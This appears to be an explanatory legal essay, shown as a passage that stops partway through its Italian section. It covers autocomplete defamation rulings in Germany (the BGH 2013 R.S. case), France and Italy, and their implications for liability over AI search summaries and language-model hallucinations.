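# Court rulings on defamation by search autocomplete and what they mean for liability over AI-generated text

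## What is search autocomplete, and what must a person show to win a claim over it?

Search autocomplete is a search engine feature that suggests ways to complete a query as the user types it. Someone who types "weather lon" sees "weather london" in a list under the search box and can click to select it. Google calls these suggestions "predictions".

Most autocomplete suggestions are harmless, but since about 2009 people and companies have sued search engines for suggesting damaging words alongside their names. *Reducing Misinformation in Query Autocompletions* (Hiemstra, 2020) lists some early suits by a French distance-learning school whose name drew the suggestion "arnaque" (scam), an Italian plaintiff with "truffatore" (con man), a former German first lady with "escort", and a Japanese man whose name brought up crimes he had nothing to do with. The courts had to decide whether two or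 three words in a drop-down list state anything, whose words they are, and what the company that runs the search engine (the operator) must do about them. Large language models now raise the same questions because they write whole paragraphs about named people. In 2026 a court in Munich had to decide whether the leading German ruling on suggestions also covers AI search summaries.

### From logged searches to a list of suggestions

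Autocomplete draws on other people's searches. Google says its software takes the letters in the search box and looks up common and trending queries that match them, so "best star trek" brings up "best star trek series" and "best star trek episodes". The order depends on language, location and freshness as well as frequency. A Californian and an Ontarian who both type "driving test" get different lists, and the Ontarian's has "centre" in the Canadian spelling. When interest in a topic is rising, a trending phrase can rank above one that is more common over the long run. If a long query has few similar past searches, the software may complete only the last part of the phrase. On its current help page, Google also lists the user's own past searches as a factor and says that some predicted words draw on "word patterns found across the web" as well as on real searches.

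Google then filters the predictions. Automated systems hold back phrases that look violent, sexually explicit, hateful, disparaging or dangerous, and phrases unlikely to lead to reliable pages, such as an unconfirmed rumour after a news event. Staff remove phrases the systems missed when someone reports them, along with close variants. Since 2016 Google has had a separate policy on names. According to its help page, it now bars predictions that link named individuals with potentially disparaging or sensitive terms, with exceptions such as phrases that help people follow current events. Filtering only stops a prediction from being displayed, so anyone can still type the whole phrase and get the same search results.

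*Dynamics in Search Engine Query Suggestions for European Politicians* (2026) points out that search companies keep the exact mechanism obscure, so the best evidence of how autocomplete works comes from published engineering descriptions. *DocQAC* (2026) outlines a simple method, in which the program stores past queries in a tree of letters, follows the branch that matches what the user has typed and returns a handful of completions. *Synthetic Prefixes to Mitigate Bias in Real-Time Neural Query Autocomplete* (Rajan, Verma and Liu, 2025) describes a more elaborate system, built at Walmart for online shopping. It fetches the 50 most popular stored queries that match the typed letters, allowing for one typing error, and a small neural network then reorders them by signals such as the season, the user's device and the category of the previous search. The engineers train that network on clicks,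 treating the suggestion a user picked as the right answer and the others on the screen as wrong. No step before the filters checks whether a phrase is true of anyone.

Suppose 1,000 people a week search for Jane Doe, an architect, on a search engine that ranks suggestions purely by the previous week's count and has no filter. In week 2, someone on a local forum hints that she cheated a client, and another 600 people search for her name with "fraud" to find out whether it is true.

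| Search | Week 1: ordinary week | Week 2: rumour spreads | Week 3: rumour over, "fraud" tops the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| jane doe architect | 500 | 500 | 300 |
| jane doe reviews | 300 | 300 | 180 |
| jane doe phone | 190 | 190 | 114 |
| jane doe fraud | 10 | 610 | 406 |

At the start of week 3, "jane doe fraud" is the top suggestion because 600 people asked a question. None of them asserted anything, and most may have concluded that the rumour was false. Only the usual 1,000 people now search for her name, and 10 of them would have typed "fraud" unprompted. The other 990 see the suggestion at the top of the list. If 40% of them click on it out of curiosity instead of making the search they had planned, that adds 396 searches, for a total of 406 for "jane doe fraud" against 300 for "jane doe architect". The suggestion therefore stays on top in week 4, and it will stay there indefinitely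 if people keep behaving the same way, even though the rumour has died out. If fewer than about a third click, "architect" returns to the top. If those who click also go back and make their original search, about half must click for "fraud" to stay on top.

Hiemstra calls this a "destructive feedback loop" and argues that users tend to select a shocking suggestion even when it merely confuses or stuns them. Engineers call the general effect presentation bias. Suggestions near the top get more clicks whatever their merit, and those clicks then train the next ranking. To counter this, Rajan and colleagues created extra training examples from queries that people had typed without autocomplete. Haak and Schaer (2026), in *Perception-Aware Bias Detection for Query Suggestions*, add that users pay little attention to the lower ranks.

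It is harder to say how strong the loop is for a damaging phrase. Hiemstra cites a measurement showing that people asked such questions about 10% less often in the year after Google removed the suggestion "are Jews evil" than in the year before. That drop is much smaller than the fall from 406 to 10 that removal would bring in Jane Doe's case. But an old prejudice draws searches even without a suggestion, unlike a rumour about one architect, and a before-and-after count cannot separate the effect of the removal from other changes that year. The rumour also need not be genuine. Researchers led by Wang showed that people can plant suggestions by deliberately submitting searches, and they found hundreds of thousands of manipulated terms on major search engines.

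### Language models and AI search summaries

A large language model also works by prediction, but it composes the text itself. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* uses the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". In training, software adjusts the model's internal numbers over millions of such sentences until its predictions improve. To answer a question, the model predicts a likely next word, adds it and repeats until the answer is complete. Several words may fit ("right", "around", "back"), and the model picks partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. An AI search summary begins with a search. Google's guide for website owners describes two techniques used for its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary results. In retrieval-augmented generation, the ranking systems fetch relevant web pages and the model writes its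 answer from them, with links. In query fan-out, the model runs related searches, so a question about a lawn full of weeds also triggers a search for "best herbicides for lawns".

Either kind of system can produce a hallucination, a false statement without support in the sources. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace much of the problem to statistics. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only its first round of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, because nothing in the text lets it tell the right date from the other 364. Facts about private people are often of this kind. They argue that later training does not fix the problem, since most tests give a point for a lucky guess and nothing for "I don't know". Retrieval helps, within limits. In *AI Overviews*, a May 2024 post,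 Google wrote that it had built the summaries to show only what top web results back up, but its help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, says they "can and will make mistakes".

The two techniques have begun to merge. *Unifying Ranking and Generation in Query Auto-Completion* (2026) describes an app store where a language model writes the suggestions and is instructed to use only a supplied list of candidate queries and the apps' own data. In May 2026, Google announced in *A new era for AI Search* a search box whose AI-powered suggestions "go beyond autocomplete". Courts therefore cannot simply assume that a user once typed a given suggestion.

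### What the claimant has to prove

In England and places whose law grew out of English law, such as Australia, Hong Kong and the United States, the usual claim is defamation. Jane Doe would first have to show that the words have a defamatory meaning, which is one that tends to lower her in the eyes of ordinary, reasonable people. The test is how such people would understand the words, regardless of what the writer meant. This is often easy to show for a newspaper article but harder for "jane doe fraud", which could mean that she committed fraud, is suspected of it, fell victim to it or lectures on it, or only that other people have searched for the two terms together.

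She must also show identification, meaning that readers would take the words to refer to her. A full name is usually enough, though one shared by hundreds of people may not be. She must then show publication, which in defamation law means communicating the statement to at least one person other than the claimant. Anyone who takes part in communicating it is a publisher, which can include a printer or a bookseller. A claimant who has seen the suggestion only on her own screen still needs evidence, or a fair inference, that somebody else saw it. England, since the Defamation Act 2013, and most of Australia, since 2021, also require serious harm to reputation.

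Common-law countries differ most on whether the claimant must prove fault. Under the traditional rule, a publisher is liable even for an honest mistake made despite taking care. In the United States, the Supreme Court has interpreted the constitution's protection of speech as requiring proof of fault. A public official or public figure must prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the risk that it was, and a private person must generally prove at least negligence. These tests depend on a person's state of mind or lack of care, so they are awkward to apply when no person chose the phrase.

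The defendant's main defence is truth. In England and Australia the defendant has to prove it, while an American claimant usually has to prove falsity. Other defences include honest opinion and privilege, which covers, for example, fair reports of court proceedings. Innocent dissemination is the most promising defence for a search engine. It protects people, such as booksellers, who pass on a statement without knowing, or having reason to know, that it is defamatory. The operator can lose this defence once it receives notice, meaning a complaint that tells it of a specific unlawful statement.

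In Germany the usual civil claim rests on the personality right, which protects a person's dignity and reputation and, in part, those of a company. The courts derive it from Articles 1 and 2 of the constitution and enforce it through sections 823 and 1004 of the Civil Code. *Google “Autocomplete”* (2013), a judgment of the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, or BGH, the highest civil court), sets out the requirements. The claimant must first show an interference with the right. To decide this, the court considers what the words would objectively mean to an unprejudiced and reasonable audience, much as an English judge would. The interference must also be attributable to the defendant and unlawful. Unlike in English law, judges decide whether it is unlawful by weighing the claimant's interests against the defendant's, because the personality right has no fixed limits. A search company's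 interests include freedom of opinion and freedom to do business. Falsity, which English law addresses through the defence of truth, is part of this weighing and can decide it, because nobody has to put up with untrue statements of fact.

What a claimant must prove also depends on the remedy. In Germany, a claimant who wants only an injunction, an order to stop, need not prove fault or even that the defendant knew of the facts that made the interference unlawful. Damages under section 823 require intent or negligence. The lower bar for injunctions helps most people in Jane Doe's position, because they want the phrase removed more than they want money. It leaves open how much an operator must do about a phrase that none of its staff has seen.

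### Whose words, and who is bound

A claimant can prove all of this and still lose if the operator only passed on someone else's words. Many legal systems limit the liability of services for material supplied by others, a rule known as intermediary protection. A company that hosts millions of posts cannot read them all, and if it were liable for each one as an author is, it would have good reason to delete anything that drew a complaint. European law therefore protects a host from liability until it learns of the unlawful item, and then requires it to act. Similarly, under the German statute in force at the time of the 2013 judgment, a service was fully liable for its own information but had only limited liability for information from others that it passed on or stored. Section 230 of a 1996 American statute goes further and bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of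 information provided by someone else.

Under any of these rules, liability depends heavily on whether the disputed words are the operator's own content. Google argued that its suggestions reflect what other users have searched for, making the company a facilitator and not a generator, according to the barrister Robin Hopkins's summary in Panopticon's *Google*. The argument has some merit because users did type the words, but Google's software selected them from the log, ranked them and showed them to people who had not asked for them.

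Generated text poses another problem for rules based on notice and removal, because they presuppose an item to remove. Çetin, Stanusch and Faddoul (2025) observe in *From “Googling” to “Asking ChatGPT”* that hosted content exists independently and can be taken down after a complaint, whereas a service has to prevent or redirect generated content as it is created.

Hardly any ruling on autocomplete suggestions binds a court in another country. In common-law systems, a decision is binding precedent only for lower courts in the same hierarchy and sometimes for the court that made it. A ruling of Australia's High Court therefore settles a point of law for Australian courts but is at most persuasive in Hong Kong, where a judge may adopt its reasoning, distinguish it or leave it aside. In Germany, a judgment of the Federal Court of Justice formally binds only the parties and the lower court that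 gets the case back, but other German courts usually follow it because an appeal would otherwise probably succeed. A ruling's significance also depends on the stage of the case. A judge who refuses to throw out a claim at the outset has decided only that it is arguable, not that the claimant should win.

How persuasive a foreign ruling is depends on the grounds for it. An American decision that applies Section 230 is of little use to a court in a country with no such statute. But courts almost anywhere can draw on a finding about how an ordinary person understands a name and an accusation side by side in a search box.

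## How did Germany's highest civil court decide who answers for a suggestion?

The leading German case began in May 2010, when a businessman whom the BGH calls R.S. typed his own name into google.de. He had founded and still chaired a company that sold food supplements and cosmetics through network marketing. The search box suggested his full name followed by either "Scientology" or "Betrug" (fraud). Google had added autocomplete to its German search engine 13 months earlier.

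R.S. and the company obtained an interim injunction on 12 May 2010. It reached Google's contact in Germany on 27 May, and the two suggestions then stopped appearing. The dispute would probably have ended if Google had signed a declaration accepting the order as final. Google refused, so the claimants brought a full lawsuit for a permanent injunction and their legal costs, and R.S. also sought financial compensation. They said that he had no connection with Scientology, that he had neither committed fraud nor been investigated for it, and that no search result linked him to either word.

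### Two defeats in Cologne

The Cologne Regional Court dismissed the claim on 19 October 2011. The law-firm digest *Google Rechtsprechung* (Google case law) quotes its reasoning. The court said a sensible user understands that a technical process produces the suggestions and that nobody has checked whether they make sense. It added that people use the same search words in many contexts, so users can't take the words as a statement without looking at the results. The judges considered a suggestion just a combination of "search variables" that could lead to any kind of result.

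This matched how German courts then treated snippets, the short extracts under each search result. According to the same digest, the Berlin appeal court had held in July 2011 that every user knows how a search engine works. The court concluded that Google therefore asserted nothing by showing an automatically shortened extract, even one that strayed from the main point of the linked page.

The Cologne appeal court upheld the dismissal on 10 May 2012. It doubted that a name plus "Betrug" had any clear meaning, but left the point open. It held that Google was at most stating that earlier users had searched for the combination or that the words appeared somewhere in the linked pages. That was true, so R.S. had to put up with it. The claimants had submitted a survey of how people understood the suggestions and asked the court to commission an expert poll. The judges saw no need for a poll because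 they were average users of search engines themselves.

This was a roughly accurate account of the software. In the example of the architect Jane Doe, "jane doe fraud" topped the list because 600 people had in fact asked that question. But a claim over reputation depends on what readers take the words to mean, and few people who see a name next to "fraud" consider that the pairing comes from other users' searches.

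### What the phrase asserts

On 14 May 2013 the BGH set the appeal judgment aside. It interpreted the suggestions itself, also without calling for a poll, and began with the words "Scientology" and "Betrug" (fraud). Press coverage had given the public definite ideas about Scientology, so putting the word beside a real person's name conveyed that the two were connected. The judges accepted that an average user might not take "Betrug" to mean the precise criminal offence. But the word conveyed at least that someone had taken advantage of another person in a morally blameworthy way, and that meaning was concrete enough.

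The judges then considered what people expect of autocomplete, starting from its commercial purpose. They reasoned that Google wants to attract users to its search engine so that it can offer its business customers a large audience. It therefore designs suggestions to be useful and does not pull random words out of what the court called an "ocean of data". It shows the combinations that others have typed most often because it assumes that these reflect real connections and will help the next user, and experience often confirms this. Users therefore expect a suggestion to relate to the name they typed, or at least think it might. The court concluded that the two suggestions asserted what *German court orders changes to Google search hints* (Jordans, 2013) translates as "a factual link" between R.S. and the two words.

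The argument does not fully support the conclusion. Users expect suggestions to be relevant, but a suggestion can be relevant without being true. Someone who has heard a rumour about R.S. and wants to check it before buying from him would find "R.S. Betrug" very helpful, whether or not the rumour is true. And a user who only thinks a connection is possible has not yet learned that one exists. German legal writers were already divided on the point. The judgment lists three who agreed with the Cologne appeal court and two who did not.

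The BGH found that "R.S. Betrug" asserts only a factual connection between R.S. and fraud, not that R.S. committed it. This makes the finding easier to defend, because a connection is far easier to read into two words than an accusation. But a weaker assertion is also more often true. If Jane Doe had lectured on fraud or been a victim of it, there would be a factual connection between her and the word. On this reasoning she would find it harder to complain, even if most people who saw the suggestion assumed she had committed fraud.

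### Why the suggestions were Google's own content

The court next had to decide who was responsible for the connection. Google's program had analysed what users typed, joined the name to the words and presented the suggestions to other users. Because the program, not a third party, had made the connection, the court treated the suggestions as coming directly from Google.

The same reasoning settled whether Google could rely on the Telemedia Act, the German statute then in force, which protected intermediaries only for other people's information. R.S. was complaining about the output of a Google program, not about anything a user had stored with Google. The court held that this output was Google's "own" content (the quotation marks are the court's), so the Act's limits on liability did not apply.

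This finding gives claimants someone to sue. With ordinary search results, a German court can require the claimant to pursue the page's author first. According to *Google Rechtsprechung*, the Mönchengladbach Regional Court rejected a claim against Google in September 2013 by someone who had not first tried to do this. A suggestion has no such author. The people who typed "R.S. Betrug" were searching in private, and R.S. had no realistic way of finding them.

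The court then weighed the two sides' interests. Google ran the feature for its own profit, but users benefited from it too. R.S. did not mind people finding his name or his role in the company. The decisive factor was that the connection was false, although no court had established this. The Cologne appeal court had dismissed the case on the ground that Google had made no such statement, so the BGH had to assume for the purposes of the appeal that R.S. was telling the truth.

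### Why Google was liable only after notice

By this point the court had found a false and damaging assertion that came directly from Google and had no statutory protection. A newspaper in that position would have lost, but the BGH held that Google was not liable for every violation its suggestions might cause.

German law on injunctions distinguishes two kinds of defendant. A direct infringer causes the violation by its own act and must stop regardless of fault. An indirect infringer contributes to a violation and is liable only if it breaches a duty to review content for unlawfulness. The BGH attributed the suggestions to Google directly but still required a breach of the duty to review, a condition that normally applies only to indirect infringers.

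The court asked what Google had done wrong. Writing and running the software was not wrong, because the constitution protects it as a business activity and Google had not designed it to spread falsehoods about anyone in particular. A damaging combination of terms arises only when users search in a certain way. But Google was not merely passive, because its program processed users' queries and formed new combinations from them. The judges contrasted this with *Google France*, a 2010 ruling of the European Court of Justice on advertising keywords, and with their own court's 2010 ruling on image thumbnails. They could fault Google only for failing to take adequate precautions against suggestions that violated people's rights. That is an omission, and the law blames a person for an omission only if they could have prevented the harm and it was reasonable to expect them to.

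The court did not think it reasonable to expect Google to check every suggestion in advance, because that would make a fast autocomplete function impossible, or at least unreasonably difficult, to run. A preventive filter might be necessary and workable in areas such as child pornography, but no filter could catch every conceivable violation of the personality right. Nothing in the words "R.S. Scientology", for example, shows whether they are true. The duty to review therefore generally begins when the operator learns of the violation. Once the affected person points out an unlawful suggestion, the operator must prevent such violations in future.

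The BGH held both that the suggestions were Google's own content and that Google had to act only after notice. Many summaries get this wrong because the court took the notice requirement from its October 2011 ruling on a blog that Google hosted for someone else, and readers who recognise a host's duty tend to assume that the court treated suggestions as third-party content. WILMAP's *Google Autocomplete, VI ZR 269/12* (2013), an entry in a Stanford University database, correctly describes Google as a creator of content and not an intermediary, but files the case under "Takedown/Act Upon Knowledge", a model of intermediary liability. Matzneller's *Federal Supreme Court Rules on Google “Autocomplete” Suggestions* (2013), written before the court had published the full text of its ruling, reports that the violation was directly attributable to the search engine and that liability depended on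 notice, but omits the finding on the statute.

| | Newspaper's own article | Google suggestion (2013 ruling) | Blog post by a stranger on Google's server (2011 ruling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose content is it? | The newspaper's | Google's | The blogger's |
| Does the statute limit liability? | No | No | Yes, for damages but not for injunctions |
| When must the company act? | Without any notice | After notice of an unlawful suggestion | After notice specific enough to confirm without a close examination |
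| Who else could the claimant sue? | The journalist | In practice, nobody | The blogger |

The court based the notice rule on what it considered reasonable for autocomplete, which assembles short phrases from other people's searches and has to do so almost instantly. If it had treated suggestions as third-party content, any other service that stored users' material could have claimed the same statutory limits on liability. Because the rule is specific to autocomplete, courts can decide differently about other features, and the Munich Regional Court refused to extend it to AI Overviews (LG München I, 2026).

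The borrowed standard also fits suggestions badly because it relies on asking the author about a complaint. Under the 2011 ruling, as *Google Rechtsprechung* summarises it, a host forwards the complaint to the blogger and deletes the post if the blogger does not reply within a reasonable time. If the blogger disputes the complaint, the host asks the complainant for an explanation. A host can thus test a complaint without knowing anything about the facts. A suggestion has no blogger to ask, and the BGH did not explain how Google was supposed to find out whether R.S. was close to Scientology. Google's easiest option is to delete whatever someone complains about, since losing one suggestion barely affects it and users can still type the phrase themselves. That would benefit real fraudsters as well as innocent people in R.S.'s position.

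### The case returns to Cologne

The BGH sent the case back to the Cologne appeal court, which had to examine whether Google had breached a duty to review and whether R.S. was entitled to money and legal costs. The BGH did not order Google to change anything, despite the headline on Jordans's news report. DW reported that Google would not have to alter its software.

The appeal court ruled on 8 April 2014. Its judges stressed more than once that the BGH's interpretation of the suggestions bound them, which suggests they had reservations about it. They barred Google from suggesting "Scientology" after R.S.'s name but rejected the claim over "Betrug" because Google had breached no duty to review. The BGH had found on the assumed facts that both words violated his rights. Under its test, the "Betrug" claim therefore failed either because Google had not received adequate notice of that suggestion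 or because it did what was required once it had.

The appeal court also refused R.S. compensation, citing the Federal Constitutional Court's case law on freedom of expression. The BGH had already noted that German courts award money for such violations only within narrow limits. After almost four years of litigation, R.S. had a permanent ban on one suggestion, which had already disappeared from google.de in May 2010.

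### Bettina Wulff and later German cases

The best-known German claimant was Bettina Wulff, whose husband Christian had been federal president until early 2012. According to Website Boosting's *Rufmord 2.0* (2012), she sued Google in the Hamburg Regional Court, in a case that made headlines in September 2012. Google's suggestions after her name included "Prostituierte" (prostitute) and "Escort", and DW's *Google don't complete* (2013) adds "red light district". She argued that the suggestions fed rumours that she had once worked in the sex trade. Her case was a strong example of the feedback loop, since many users had presumably only wanted to read about a president's wife.

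Her suit was still pending in late 2012, when the only appeal judgment in R.S.'s case favoured Google. According to some academic papers, a court later found for her, but other reports describe a settlement in 2015. A settlement would have left no ruling on the law, and even a regional court's judgment would carry much less weight than the BGH's. Her case is therefore a poor authority for the German rule, although writers often cite it.

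German decisions since then have mostly dealt with the limits of the duty. Later in 2014 the Cologne Regional Court issued an injunction against Google for blocking a suggestion only partly, according to the claimant's lawyers at LHR. In 2018 the BGH ruled on ordinary search results and was stricter with claimants. According to LG München I's summary of that ruling, a search engine has to act only after specific notice of a violation that is obvious and recognisable at first glance. The judges reasoned that a search company has no contact with the people who write the pages and usually cannot investigate their claims.

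The 2013 judgment does not require the violation to be obvious. If courts added that requirement to autocomplete cases, most claimants would struggle, because nobody can tell at first glance whether a businessman has links to Scientology. The case for adding it is weaker than for search results, where the claimant can still pursue the author of the page. But the operator faces much the same practical difficulty, as it knows no more about R.S. than about the people on the pages it lists.

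Claimants can still lose on other grounds. In 2023 the Frankfurt appeal court refused an injunction over Google's autocomplete function, according to the title of a note in the journal *Computer und Recht*, *OLG Frankfurt* (2023). Such a refusal need not conflict with the BGH's ruling, under which a claim fails if the connection is true, the word is too vague to assert one, the operator's interests prevail, or the operator responded properly to the complaint.

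### Objections to the ruling

The court objected to Google's suggesting "R.S. Betrug" to people who had typed only a name. Users could still search for the phrase, and Google could still show them results. Google's spokesman Kay Oberbeck was therefore not quite right when he complained that the court had made the company "responsible for the search terms used by its users".

The legal scholar Martin Husovec, who quotes Oberbeck's remark in *Liability for Algorithm Design & Big Data* (2013), thought the court sometimes contradicted itself, and he pointed to two consecutive sentences of the judgment. In the first, the court holds Google responsible in principle for its suggestions because it produced them. In the second, it concludes that Google "therefore" deserves blame only for failing to take adequate precautions. The second does not clearly follow from the first, since someone who produces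 a false statement is normally liable for it even without a warning. The BGH could have reached its notice rule much more simply by treating the suggestions as users' content.

Husovec reconciles the two sentences by reading the court as separating ownership of content from wrongful conduct. A company that only stores what users submit has the statutory protection. A company that adopts users' material as its own, for instance by presenting it under its own name, is liable like an author. A company whose software processes users' material into something new owns the result, but acts wrongfully only if it fails to intervene when it should have. This reading explains the outcome and fits the judges' remark that damaging combinations arise only through users' behaviour. But the judges never set out such a scheme. Joining two words that users had already typed together also involves very little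 processing, and the scheme does not settle how much more a company could do before it counted as an author.

Husovec also objects on grounds of European law. The E-Commerce Directive, which the Telemedia Act implemented, protected hosts of information "provided by a recipient of the service". He argues that those words must mean the same thing throughout the EU, because otherwise a national court could remove the protection just by labelling users' input as the company's own content. He suggests that search terms are arguably information that users provide and Google stores. He concedes that Google might still lose the protection because it does more than store search terms passively, although he thinks that test, from *Google France*, is a misreading of the directive.

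For someone who mainly wants a suggestion removed, the hosting protection matters less than it seems. It covers damages but still lets courts issue injunctions, and Husovec notes that they can do so whether or not the company knew. The BGH denied Google the protection but made even an injunction depend on notice. For injunctions, Google was arguably better off as the owner of the content than it would have been as a protected host. A claim for damages could still depend on the European question, but R.S. received no money in any case.

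A commenter on Husovec's post doubted that the German result was so unusual. In 2011 a Milan court denied Yahoo's video service the hosting protection because the service played too active a part, but the court refused to make Yahoo monitor uploads and held it liable only because it had ignored a notice. Husovec replied that the Italian judges had still treated the videos as other people's content. The comparison suggests that the notice rule owes more to the scale of these services than to any theory of authorship. Judges who doubt that a company can check everything will look for a way to let it wait for complaints, however they classify the content.

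If an operator only has to act after a complaint, the person affected must discover the suggestion first. R.S. found his by typing his own name. Someone else might never see the damaging phrase, because suggestions vary with place and time, while customers and employers elsewhere see it every day. The BGH considered general checks in advance unworkable. That was easier to accept in 2013 than it is now, because Google's filter for suggestions about named people holds back potentially disparaging terms before anyone complains. The filter cannot distinguish true accusations from false ones, so it also suppresses some that are true. But the BGH tied the operator's duty to what is possible and reasonable, and Google's practice is good evidence that it can do more in advance than the judges assumed.

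## Why did courts in France, Italy and Japan disagree?

Between February and June 2013, courts in four countries ruled on autocomplete suggestions. The German judges held Google responsible once it had notice. France's highest civil court cleared Google twice, a Milan court ruled once for it and once partly against it, and a Tokyo court ordered it to pay damages. Google used the same software in all four countries, and the suggested words were often similar.

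The courts disagreed partly because French claimants mostly sued under a press law that requires intent. But Paris judges applying that law also disagreed with each other about whether a company says what its software displays, and so did Italian judges applying Italian law.

### The Paris cases, 2009 to 2012

In an early case, Google's first of ten suggestions for the name of the energy supplier Direct Energie was "arnaque" (scam). On 7 May 2009 the Paris Commercial Court found that this would at least make people suspect the company of questionable business practices. According to *Search engine liability for autocomplete suggestions* (Karapapa and Borghi, 2015), the judges thought Google was involuntarily taking part in a campaign against the company. The judges did not regard removing the suggestion as a disproportionate limit on free expression.

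Later claimants mostly relied on the Press Act of 29 July 1881. Article 29 defines defamation as alleging a specific fact that harms someone's honour or reputation, and insult as an expression of contempt or abuse that alleges no fact. Both are criminal offences, and civil courts apply the same definitions when a victim sues for damages. Both offences require intention, but the courts presume it, so the defendant has to rebut that presumption. The offences also require a responsible person, so claimants sued Google's chief executive, as the website's "director of publication", along with the company.

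The Paris court of first instance was inconsistent from the start. On 22 July 2010 it ruled for Google in a case brought by Omnium Finance, because users would see the suggestion as a search tool, not as Google's statement about the company. Seven weeks later it ruled against Google in the case of Pierre B., who had received a three-year sentence for corrupting a minor. Google suggested "viol" (rape), "condamné" (sentenced) and "sataniste" after his name. The court held that these words were defamatory, at least by insinuation. It also doubted that an algorithm alone had produced them, since Yahoo offered completely different suggestions for the same search. This difference proves little, because Yahoo had its own users and search records.

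On 14 December 2011, the Paris appeal court reversed the Pierre B. judgment but ruled against Google over another suggestion in *Eric S., Google c./ Lyonnaise de garantie* (2011). Anyone who typed "Lyonnaise de g" saw three suggestions, the third of which was "lyonnaise de garantie escroc" (crook). The company had complained on 28 October 2010, and a bailiff found the phrase still there on 7 December.

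Google argued that no person had thought or expressed the suggested phrase. The judges replied that Google's business was to circulate human thoughts and that an algorithm was only a means of organising and presenting them. They noted that Google already kept pornographic, violent and hateful phrases out of its suggestions, so people could intervene. Its chief executive had also known about the phrase since the October letter and had done nothing. Lyonnaise de garantie had asked for 50,000 euros, but the court awarded it one euro and ordered the phrase removed.

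The type of offence may partly explain why the two cases ended differently. Pierre B. alleged defamation, and Karapapa and Borghi report that the excuse of good faith succeeded in his case. Lyonnaise de garantie alleged insult, and the judges found nothing to rebut the presumption of bad faith.

Two months later, the Tribunal de grande instance de Paris argued against the automation defence in more detail in *Kriss Laure / Larry P., Google Inc* (2012). Kriss Laure sold diet products through network marketing, much like R.S.'s company in the German case, and Google suggested "secte" (sect or cult) after its name. Google submitted a translation of the October 2011 Cologne judgment dismissing R.S.'s claim, but the Paris judges noted only that nobody claimed German law applied.

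The judges reasoned that algorithms come from human minds, and that people at Google had chosen both the method and its purpose. A Google employee had stated that the feature saves users time and helps them find relevant results they might not have thought of. The judges concluded that a suggestion directs curiosity towards a subject, and that the most eye-catching phrase will climb the list fastest. They called this a "snowball effect", which is the feedback loop that Hiemstra described.

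Google also produced a survey in which the average user saw "kriss laure secte" as a query, not a sentence. The court answered that a query can still have a meaning. It compared suggestions to headlines on a magazine cover at a newsstand, which people read without opening the magazine. Yahoo had removed the same suggestion when Kriss Laure asked, which made it hard for Google to argue that removal was impossible.

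### How automation came to exclude intention

The Cour de cassation (2013), France's highest civil court, rejected this approach. It had already upheld the appeal judgment against Pierre B. on 19 February 2013. Karapapa and Borghi quote the court as accepting that the suggestions were defamatory in their literal sense. But the court said that judges assessing intention had to consider the expressions' purpose, which was to help users reach websites about the subject.

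On 19 June 2013, in case no. 12-17.591, the court quashed the judgment in favour of Lyonnaise de garantie and sent the dispute to the Versailles appeal court. It reasoned that the process that joined the company's name to "escroc" was purely automatic and its results random, so Google had not intended to make the remark or to give the words any meaning beyond their juxtaposition and their function as a search aid. Without that intent, the court held, there could be no insult under the Press Act.

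The argument is strongest when a phrase first appears. Insulting someone means expressing contempt for them, and a program that counts searches has none. Its engineers chose to show popular searches, but they did not choose to call Lyonnaise de garantie a crook, and they may not know the company exists.

The Cour de cassation denied only that Google had wanted to give the phrase a meaning of its own. Readers might still find one, and the company that sued might suffer from it. Karapapa and Borghi quote the court as saying that suggestions are "devoid of any intrinsic meaning", but those words come from Google's grounds of appeal, which are printed after the judgment.

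Calling the autocomplete suggestions "random" was a mistake, because they depend on how often people search for a phrase. Although Google could not foresee this particular suggestion, it could foresee that a list based on popularity would sometimes repeat rumours.

The ruling is also weak because it did not discuss Google's refusal to act on the complaint. Lyonnaise de garantie had told Google exactly which phrase it objected to, so people at Google knew what the program was displaying and could have stopped it, but the phrase stayed up. Arguably, keeping an accurate record of popular searches is still not an expression of contempt, but refusing to act on a complaint is a human decision.

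### Negligence as another route in France

The June ruling concerned only the Press Act, and in October a claimant won on a different basis. Bruno L. had found "escroc" and "secte" after his name in both the suggestions and the "related searches" on the results page. He sued for insult or, failing that, for harm caused by fault or negligence under articles 1382 and 1383 of the Civil Code (now 1240 and 1241). The Paris court of first instance ruled on 23 October 2013, and AFJE (2015), the French association of company lawyers, reproduces most of its reasoning.

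The insult claim failed because the judges accepted that an automatic process had produced the phrases and that Google had not intended to display them. Google then argued that the Civil Code could not apply either, because French law allows claims over insulting words only under the Press Act. The court replied that this rule exists to protect freedom of expression, and it had already accepted Google's argument that the phrases were not human expression.

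For the same reason, the court refused to apply Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees freedom of expression to "everyone". In its view, the article did not protect a machine whose first advertised benefit was to rest the user's fingers. Karapapa and Borghi call this reading surprisingly narrow, because Article 10 also covers the right to receive information, which users have even if a machine supplies it. The court noted, however, that anyone interested could still type the two phrases.

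The Press Act gives defendants unusual protection, including a deadline of only three months for bringing a claim. Google lost that protection by arguing that its suggestions were automated and therefore fell outside the Act.

The court then found two faults by Google. In a letter of 15 February 2011, Google had refused to remove the phrases, saying only that they were automatic and reflected statistics. The phrases were still there on 10 March, although Google had introduced the feature, could delete them and knew the harm they were causing.

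The other fault, which did not depend on notice, was that Google gave users no explanation of related searches and only a vague one of autocomplete, behind a "learn more" link. A survey Google submitted showed that 83% of users did not click the link. Those who did would read that the suggestions were "pertinent" (relevant), which implied more than popularity. The judges added that even an explanation based on popularity could mislead, because it would suggest that people were widely debating Bruno L.'s honesty. This makes it doubtful that any warning would have been enough.

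Bruno L. received 4,000 euros for non-material harm and 4,000 for legal costs. The court ordered Google to remove both phrases within a month or pay 1,000 euros a day. His company received nothing, because its name did not appear in the suggestions and it had never asked Google to remove them. This was only a first-instance judgment, but it does not contradict the Cour de cassation, which had ruled on press offences, not negligence.

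### Italy: the same law with different results

The best-known Italian case involved a businessman, A.B., who ran courses on finance, including trading, and advertised mainly online. When a user typed his surname followed by "t" or "tr", perhaps on the way to "trading", Google suggested "truffa" (fraud) and "truffatore" (fraudster). His lawyer complained, but Google left the suggestions in place. In January 2011 a Milan judge ordered Google to remove them and to pay a sum for each day of delay.

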